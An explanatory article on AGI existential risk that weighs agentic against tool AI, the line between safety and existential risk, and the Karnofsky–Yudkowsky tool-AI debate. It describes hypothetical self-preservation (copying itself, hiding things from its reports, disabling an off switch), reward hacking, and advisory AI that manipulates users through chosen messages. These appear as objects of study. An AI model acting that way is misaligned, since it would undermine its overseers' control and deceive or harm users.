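# AI safety, AGI existential risk, and whether agentic AI differs in kind from AI used as a tool

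## What is the claim that agentic AGI is a separate problem?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They disagree among themselves and with their critics about where the danger would come from. Some hold that it comes from AGI that pursues goals, and that this is a separate problem from the harm people do with AI or suffer through its faults. Others hold that goal-seeking systems are one part of a single field of AI risk.

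A company might use AI as a tool to rank job applicants. If the program learned from past hiring decisions that favoured some groups, it might place qualified people from other groups near the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes biased hiring among the harms that AI already causes. If an auditor found the bias, the company could retrain the program or stop using it, and the program would do nothing to prevent either.

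In the other case, a firm puts a general AI in charge of a long engineering project, which it plans months ahead. The firm's own staff could stop the project by changing the plan or switching the system off, so the system's plan comes to include preventing that. It might copy itself to other computers or leave things out of its reports. Nobody asked for this or meant harm. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning the system seeks it because it helps with another goal.

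The second case is hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that AI systems could not yet do this but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible and recommended continued monitoring.

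### Tools, agents and agentic AGI

Tool AI returns information or a plan and leaves the decision and the action to a person. The hiring program is tool AI as long as a recruiter makes the choice. Tools can do damage because they are faulty or because of misuse, in which a person intends harm and uses AI to cause it. The engineering case is a failure of alignment rather than a faulty tool or misuse. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

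The word "agent" has two uses that are easy to confuse. An AI agent is a present-day product in which a model repeatedly chooses and takes actions with software tools until a task is done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 of them, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task independently, though it could rely on the user for critical decisions. It had to break a high-level objective into subgoals, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

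Agentic AGI is a possible future system, a general AI that pursues long-range goals and chooses its own subgoals. A product that can book a flight from a one-line request may pass every test in the index and still be far from agentic AGI.

Neither term implies a mind. Staufer and colleagues say they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, likewise distinguishes the technical term from agency in philosophy, which concerns intention and the mental states that cause an action. Both sides of the dispute over AGI can argue from behaviour alone. Grey and Segerie call a system agentic when it reliably steers events towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program does this when it heads for checkmate whatever the opponent plays, and we can say so without assuming that it wants to win.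 Goal-directedness is how far such steering explains what a system does.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. Scaffolding turns it into an agent. This is ordinary program code around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, so the model has a record of the task at each step. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final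 answer. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the program replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

So the goal of such an agent can be a line of plain English. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini welcome this in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, because people can read the agent's goals, and they expect its behaviour to be predictable. Their view conflicts with simply equating agency with danger.

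How much harm an agent can do also depends on its affordances, the actions and resources available to it, such as web access, money or running code. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal and technical critique, faults a European Commission report for defining agentic AI as several agents working together. It argues that the number of models matters little because the capacity for harm comes from the loop and from what the tools permit. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, lists changes that widen an agent's reach and amplify its risks, including moves from read-only tools to tools that act, from closed settings to open ones, and from low stakes to high. None of these changes requires the agent to have a long-range goal. A developer could give a system with very modest goals the power to delete a company's records, which is one reason to ask whether goals or permissions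 explain more of the danger.

### Herd's three claims

Seth Herd's short essay *AGI isn't just a technology*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 September 2023, argues that agentic AGI is a separate problem. Herd spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to alignment research, and he puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%. The essay makes three claims.

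**Herd argues that risks from fully agentic AGI should not be mixed with other AI risks.** Herd calls a system fully agentic if it pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals, such as keeping people from interfering. Ordinary technologies do what their designers built them to do, with accidents and side effects such as boiler explosions. These effects can be severe, and Herd grants that AI without full agency might even pose existential risks. But Herd sees a great difference between a thing that kills by accident or through misuse and one that plans to kill. Herd considers the agentic risks both more severe and easier to grasp, and would therefore discuss them first and clearly mark the change of topic before turning to the others. Part of this is advice about how to hold a debate, which someone could accept while doubting the theory behind it, or the reverse.

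**Worried and unworried people differ mainly over agency.** Herd suspects that sceptics who call AI "a technology" are often not picturing a system with full agency. If they did, they might worry too, and Herd would worry far less if no such system were coming. Some sceptics do see AI this way. Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi, James Evans and a fourth co-author argued that language models are cultural and social technologies, and that it is a mistake to see them as autonomous agents on the way to AGI. The fourth co-author recalls this argument in an essay reposted by Digital Humanities Now. On the worried side, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats agency as a variable that separates futures in which catastrophe is the default from futures in which advanced AI resembles a tool.

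*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence on this second claim. Field surveyed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Those who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if Herd's claim were true.

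The averages for each profession fit it less well. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers scored 2.57 on the statement that future AIs will be tools, and academics scored 3.09. On whether people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, the scores were 1.29 and 2.93. On whether AGI is too far away to worry about, they were 1.86 and 3.18. The two groups disagreed more about control and timing than about whether AI will have goals. Herd could answer that doubts about the off switch are really doubts about agents. That may be partly right, but it does not explain the gap over timing. Not every worried person has agents in mind, either. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI, and that the real source is slow structural harm to society. The sample was small, with safety researchers making up 9.3% of it, and correlations cannot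 show which belief came first.

**Agency will come because it is useful.** Herd adopts the writer Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents because people want systems that get things done. Herd adds that setting subgoals helps a system solve problems, since it can reason backwards from the result it needs and divide a hard task into easier ones. Developers who want better problem-solving therefore have a reason to build it in. In the discussion below the essay, Herd allows one exception, a drastic step that makes agentic AGI impossible to build, probably with the help of powerful tool AI. The other two claims depend heavily on this one, as Herd says that putting agentic AGI first is a good strategy only if such systems are likely before long.

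One commenter there objected that language models had turned out intelligent without showing any drive to change the world, and that they react to a stimulus and then go silent. Herd agreed that the models of 2023 had strikingly little agency but expected that to change, and in one respect it has. The essay described humans as unique in making long-range plans with subgoals, but by the end of 2025 a product had to be able to break an objective into subgoals to be among the 30 in the agent index. An agent loop also keeps a model working until the task is finished. But the user still sets the task, so the spread of these products does not by itself answer the commenter's point about drive.

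### What "different in kind" could mean

Herd complicates the case for a separate problem by calling agency "a branching spectrum". A saw, a chess program, a language model and a human being have different amounts and types of it. If so, there may be no obvious point where one problem stops and another begins. But a gradual increase can still lead to a difference in kind, as when a lump of uranium grows gram by gram until it can sustain a chain reaction. Whether agency has a similar threshold depends on what changes as a system gains more of it.

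Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause, to find where people can intervene, and by severity, to set priorities. Their scheme suggests three tests of whether agentic AI differs in kind from AI used as a tool.

The first test is whether agentic AI causes harm by a different mechanism. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can do it directly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, gives agentic AI its own category for similar reasons. Yet one of its examples is an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly, which is still an accident, even though no person carries out the deletion. Herd's mechanism is narrower, because the system would do harm by competently pursuing its goal when people were an obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places loss of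 control under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated facts and flawed code, and anyone who agrees with that grouping will doubt that the mechanism is new.

A second test is whether agents and tools need different safeguards. Auditing the hiring program works because the program does nothing to mislead the auditor. Audits would be much less effective against a system whose plans took them into account. Speed alone may defeat some safeguards. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that an agent acting at machine pace leaves no room for meaningful human review of each decision. However, limits on permissions apply to both tools and agents, and if such measures were enough for agentic AGI, engineers would have little use for the distinction.

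The remaining test is the size of the worst outcome. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Biased hiring is far below both thresholds, but comparing it with agentic AGI is unfair because the hiring program is narrow and weak as well as being a tool. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours tools over agents because, it argues, tools extend human agency and agents replace it, but it makes the same unequal comparison by defining tool AI as specialised. A fair test would compare agentic AGI with equally capable tool AI used by people who may intend harm.

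The tests can give different answers. For example, a group that used a powerful tool to design a pathogen might kill as many people as a runaway AGI, but the mechanism would differ and other safeguards would apply. Herd's advice to keep the topics apart could still hold, since it needs only a difference in mechanism or safeguards. But severity would no longer be a reason to take agentic AGI first, so that advice would depend on Herd's other reason, that the agentic risks are easier to grasp.

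## Where does the line between AI safety and existential risk run?

Herd draws a line around agentic AGI. A more common line separates "AI safety" from existential risk, but researchers disagree about what belongs on each side. Some use "AI safety" for all work against harm from AI. Others reserve it for work against catastrophe, and call research on present harms such as bias and loss of privacy "AI ethics". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead sort harms by intention, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate harm to security. A runaway AGI and a biased medical program therefore both fall under safety, while a terrorist's misuse of AI falls under security, regardless of how many people it kills.

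### Four criteria

People separate AI safety from existential risk by at least four criteria: when the harm comes, how large it is, what causes it and how capable the AI system is. They often switch between these criteria without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found this in how researchers use "near-term" and "long-term". One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those "society is grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a far greater extent, with much more advanced AI. These definitions leave out any harm that today's AI causes so slowly that society has not yet noticed it.

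Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects far in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the research cover harms of every size or mainly the largest?

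Capabilities and impacts both involve time, which is why people confuse them. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a topic, and they often conflict. A researcher who wants to prevent the worst outcomes has to accept speculation, and one who insists on solid evidence will mostly study harms that have already happened.

The scheme also shows that if "long-term" always means advanced AI, hardly anyone studies how today's AI will affect society over several decades. It may, for example, be changing what people expect to keep private or making present inequalities harder to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone work mostly on such questions because they think the field has neglected them.

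People can argue past each other when they mix up the criteria. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Etzioni had answered a claim about the size of a danger with evidence about its timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet.

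Their dimensions do not include cause, the criterion that matters most to Herd. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use cause to distinguish two routes to human extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon. The second is AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. Discussions of the second route usually assume AGI or something beyond it, but much less capable AI can be dangerous when misused. Swoboda and colleagues cite a drug-discovery program that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

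The table applies the four criteria to six cases. The entries are rough, and researchers would dispute several of them.

| Case | When does the harm come? | How large could it be? | What causes it? | How capable is the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program ranks qualified people too low | Now | Many damaged careers | Accident | Narrow, already in use |
| A chatbot gives false medical advice | Now | Injury or death of individual users | Accident | General-purpose, already in use |
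| A cleaning robot covers its camera so that it sees no mess | Now or soon | A dirty floor | Misaligned goal | Modest |
| Data-hungry AI erodes privacy | Gradually, over decades | A whole society, perhaps permanently | Ordinary use, without fault or ill will | Already in use |
| A small group designs a pathogen with AI | Possibly soon | Up to extinction | Misuse | A specialised tool may be enough |
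| An agentic AGI disables its off switch and takes control | In the future, if at all | Up to extinction | Misaligned goal | AGI or beyond |

All four criteria separate the hiring program and the chatbot from the agentic AGI, but they conflict on the other cases. The pathogen matches the agentic AGI in the size of the harm but has a different cause. The cleaning robot shares a cause with the agentic AGI but otherwise resembles the hiring program. The loss of privacy comes late even though it needs only today's AI. It also fits none of the usual causes, because the companies may be doing what they intended, with systems that work as designed.

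The size of a harm is also harder to judge than the table suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political harm from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, a harm that looks small on its own may add to a much larger danger.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue instead that the line depends on who is harmed, not how severely, so that researchers count a threat to everyone as a catastrophe and lasting harm to Black people as mere bias. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Their definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety from the start, which would produce part of this result, so they also checked the vocabulary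 of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

These figures are good evidence that the field keeps the topics apart, but weaker evidence of why. Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. A field that mostly studies models would neglect racial harm along with nearly every other harm to particular people.

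### The case against a line

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, draw no line between AI safety and existential risk. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This definition covers work on algorithmic bias, terrorism and agentic AI. It leaves out parts of AI ethics, since questions about legitimate power, for instance, are often not about reducing harm.

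They observe that many researchers use the term differently, treating AI safety as the study of catastrophe from future systems. Their method is conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept would best serve a given purpose. They want a concept of AI safety that explains what unites the research people already regard as central to the field, and that helps to reduce harm from AI.

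On explanation, they argue that a definition restricted to catastrophe would break up work that belongs together. Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods are largely the same whatever the size of the harm. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. Someone who studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss their shared cause.

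Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities that try to reduce harm from AI. The first chooses projects and consults experts based only on how much harm they could prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because it will work against catastrophe whenever that is the best use of its resources, and can also do better work that the second community would miss. They extend this argument to any separate field for existential risk, whatever its name, and recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

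This part of the argument assumes much of what it needs to prove. The unrestricted community does best largely because it can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. A real community might favour work on harms it can already measure, and a separate field could then protect work on dangers that have not yet appeared. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that research on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess. They use this to argue against a definition based on future catastrophe, but it is also a reason to expect a single field to neglect future dangers.

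Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad definition. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who come to the subject from other directions, misleads the public about the field, and could lead people who doubt the predictions of disaster to resist safety measures in general. To find out what AI safety researchers study, they searched two research databases on 1 November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and collected 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, in which messy or unusual data make a model fail. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covered AI that bypasses its reward signal or resists correction and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

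Their search influenced this result. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of work on reliability, although they dropped papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, and included only a few preprints. So the review doesn't measure how much work on existential risk exists, but it does show that a large body of safety research is about other things. Silva and Oduro found something similar even though they excluded general reliability and defined safety narrowly. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

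The same technical fault can also cause either a trivial harm or an existential one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) helped set the field's early technical agenda. It concerned accidents in machine learning, and one of its five problems was reward hacking. Developers train some systems with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. Reward hacking happens when the system finds a way to raise the number without doing the job. For example, if the cleaning robot in the table is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by covering its camera instead of cleaning.

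Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect reward hacking to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios of AI that deceives people in pursuit of a goal. A more capable system would have more ways to increase its reward, and some might involve controlling the people who assign it. Learning to design rewards without such loopholes might help prevent both minor failures, such as a floor left dirty, and catastrophe.

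Herd's reason for separating the topics still holds despite this example, because problems with the same cause can need different remedies. Neither the robot nor the hiring program does anything to prevent its own repair, but a system that plans ahead might. As Herd grants, this distinction does not separate small harms from existential ones. It also does not require two fields, since researchers within a single field could easily say when they are changing topic.

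*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason for caution about a broad label. It recommends dropping the term "AI safety" if the term makes a hard problem look easy. The hard problem is building an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger. Building an AI that is safe because it can do nothing useful is far easier.

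### Does separation do harm?

Discussing two topics separately does little harm, but research communities that separate may stop learning from each other. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far safety and ethics research have separated. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They used the keywords to label each paper and author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

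They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The two camps were similar in size, so random pairing would give about 50%, and tests with randomised networks confirmed that chance does not explain the difference. Chains of up to five co-author links also connected fewer pairs of people from different camps, 16.9% compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were shuffled.

However, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and the 83.1% figure seems to have no separate place for their links. The study reports that 73.5% of safety collaborations and 68.2% of ethics collaborations stayed within their own camp. For each link between the camps, there were therefore about 2.8 links inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics. Together these are 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, with no links to mixed authors counted separately. The figure either omits those links or assigns each mixed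 author to one camp, and both choices would hide some of the contact between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the connection between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they still lay on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced this share to zero, but it did the same in both kinds of randomised network.

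The study also does not show whether the separation does harm. Specialists usually work with other specialists, and we cannot tell whether this divide is unusual without a comparison between two other neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work. Their safety camp is much broader than existential risk. According to Silva and Oduro, it includes research on robustness and on explaining what models do, so many of its members may never have worked on catastrophe.

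Critics often argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the damage AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about how AI affects society. Some people who worry about extinction openly rank it above present harms. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction these other issues would "cease to even matter".

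Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the same institute, set out this distraction argument step by step. It starts from four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that does not exist yet.

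The argument then adds that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and they note that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Attention to one kind of harm doesn't always reduce attention to the other, since rules against present harms may also reduce future ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little about existential risk.

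The Californian example is out of date, because Newsom signed a law on advanced AI in 2025. Silva and Oduro cite that law and one in New York as a sign that political attention has shifted towards catastrophic risk. But these laws do not prove that legislators did less about anything else.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on individuals through three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have, though only the third experiment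 included all three ratings.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the latter increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

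One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, which had more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be due to chance.

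So reading a few headlines about extinction probably does not make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. The experiments don't show what years of such headlines would do. They are also weak evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a funder has to divide a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

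Silva and Oduro's counts come closer to a test of institutions. Between 2020 and 2025, safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers at the ten conferences they counted. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, whereas we would expect its share to fall if safety had been pushing it out. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many researchers, but we cannot tell that from counting papers.

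Company policies show a clearer imbalance. The safety frameworks of leading AI developers set out which dangers require a company to act before it goes further with a model. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The only ones they name as covering discrimination are NVIDIA's and Cohere's. That is a difference in priority, but to count it as evidence of distraction, we would need some reason to think that the other companies would have included discrimination if nobody had warned about catastrophe.

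## Would an AI that only gives advice be safe?

Herd's warnings about agentic AGI would matter less if a system that only gives advice could provide most of AGI's benefits. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that it probably could. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which studied how to build a superhuman AI whose goals match human values. His objection, which a LessWrong reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed without argument that an AGI would be an agent.

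### Karnofsky's argument

His example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. Tricking the user would serve no purpose, because nothing in the program depends on whether anyone drives the route.

Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then reports the result to the user, with the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

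1. In almost all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from whatever the program does with it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could simply have displayed its top candidates with their scores.
2. General intelligence probably has the same structure, since it seems to involve considering several actions and scoring them before taking any. Karnofsky was not highly confident of this.
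3. Programmers who can build the calculation can therefore tell the program to report the result, and leave out any instructions to act on it.
4. Neither half of such a program tells it to bring anything about in the world, so there is no reason to expect deceptive reports.
5. A tool-AGI is therefore possible and would be far safer than an agent. Because nearly all software already works this way, it is also what we should expect by default.

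Karnofsky answered three objections he had heard in conversation. The first was that an AGI will probably arise by rewriting its own code and will end up as an agent. He replied that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and get a better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. He argued that it would not need to, because it could recommend collecting the data and explain why. The third was that somebody will build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore alignment research, so security measures would be needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

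### What the program would look like

A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had discussed how such a program might work. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, defended the institute's work, and the published record includes six weeks of emails that followed the call. Karnofsky's sketch of the program comes to this:

```
goal = understand(request)
for each possible action:
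    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
report(the action with the highest score)
```

Suppose a city asks how to reduce flood damage. The first line turns the request into a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, with higher scores for better ones. The program then predicts the result of each possible action, such as building a wall or moving houses, and scores that result. Finally, it reports the best plan, broken into parts, with predictions for different dates and conditions. Replacing `report` with `execute` would turn the program into an agent.

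Karnofsky thought that only the program's `predict` step had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time. He imagined it as human prediction running on better hardware. Because the data and the list of actions are fixed, he saw nothing in the program that would acquire more computers or rewrite its own code.

Tallinn's main worry was the `predict` function, which he called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. If the program can answer any question an AGI could answer, this function contains almost everything that makes an AGI powerful. Tallinn asked what would stop it from causing harm while working on a very hard problem, for instance by taking over more hardware to finish the calculation. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only a calculation, and that people also imagine the consequences of an action without performing it. His answer is convincing for a program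 that can use only the computer it was given, but weaker for one that has to decide how to investigate a question, because investigation can involve action.

Tallinn also pointed out that somebody could connect the tool to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best next action and carried out each answer. His example asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to build, but he did not expect people to let a tool act until they were very confident that it was safe. The scaffolding around today's AI agents does much the same job as Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky was right that reporting and acting can be separate, but a developer can connect them with a little ordinary code.

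In the emails, Karnofsky called a tool-AGI "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about Tallinn's master program. But he claimed that a tool-AGI would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that the program sounds safe mainly because its description is in English. Four of its components are "magical", by which he meant that nobody has said how they work:

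- understanding what the user wants
- modelling the world well enough to predict the consequences of an action
- finding a good plan without checking every possible one
- explaining the plan to the user.

The sketch requires a computer to go through every possible action, which no computer could do, so a planning component is necessary. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, and in 2012 they still could not calculate the shortest solution for every position. A planner for real-world problems would also have to look for good plans rather than perfect ones. The plan it found would depend on its search method as well as the user's goal, so understanding the goal would not be enough to predict the plan.

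The explanation is where Yudkowsky disagreed most directly with Karnofsky. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. No user can read that, so an advisory program has to choose a shorter explanation from the many it could give. To choose, it needs a standard, and an obvious one is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs about what the plan would do. The last line of the program then becomes something like this:

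```
for each possible message:
    beliefs = predict(what the user will believe after reading it)
    score = match(beliefs, what the plan would really do)
show(the message with the highest score)
```

The program is still doing the same kind of search, but now the actions are its own messages and the outcomes are states of the user's mind. Although it was supposed only to report, it is choosing what to say by the effect on the user.

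Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no way, that the patient will soon die, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost, so the answer fully meets the request. The prediction is also accurate, but only because the report led to the death.

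Other standards for choosing messages have different problems. A program that chose messages by how good the outcome would be might tell the patient something false that led to a good result. One that chose them by how happy the patient would be might persuade the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is not yet a design and that the obvious ways of making it precise are dangerous, though he did not say that any particular failure was certain.

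However, the program that Karnofsky sketched would not necessarily give the fatal answer. It scores things the patient could do, such as taking a medicine. The fatal answer is something the program says, and the program would choose it only if it scored its own statements by their effects. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that `predict` could mean estimating what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if the program displayed it. Only under the second reading could an answer score well by driving the patient to despair. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* similarly argued that tools tend to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it, so somebody would have to program the harmful behaviour deliberately.

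Karnofsky made a related proposal in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. The program would display its plan by a fixed procedure that did not choose words for their effect on the reader. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but would at least be hard, because every plan has a vast number of consequences. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might erase everyone's music. A procedure that listed every consequence would never finish, and one that listed only the important ones would need to encode the fact that people care about music.

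A fixed procedure removes the incentive to manipulate, but it may leave out the fact that would have made the user refuse. How serious that is depends on how well people can understand what the software is doing. Karnofsky thought developers had repeatedly made software understandable. His example was Google Maps, which does not reason like a person but shows its result clearly on a map. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

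### Armstrong's argument that tools lead to agents

Stuart Armstrong extended this criticism in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined asking a superintelligent tool for plans to prevent human suffering. We could easily reject killing everyone and choose curing all diseases, but a real list would be much longer, and most of its plans would be harder to judge. A plan might consist of running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The user would depend on the tool's summary to learn what those steps would cause.

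The rule for writing summaries would therefore need nearly as much care as the goals of an agent. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, the tool might rank highly a plan that rewires human minds to agree. People would also struggle to train the tool by comparing summaries, because they would not know what the summaries left out. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong thought this was weak protection when a plan affected the whole future.

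He also thought that a tool would favour plans nobody would stop. If a plan began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would give up on it after a few deaths, and it would fail. The highest-scoring plans are therefore those people would carry out in full, because the plans are either good or seductive. This holds only if the tool accounts for people's reactions. A tool could instead rank plans as if people would follow every step, but its plans might then fail whenever somebody hesitated.

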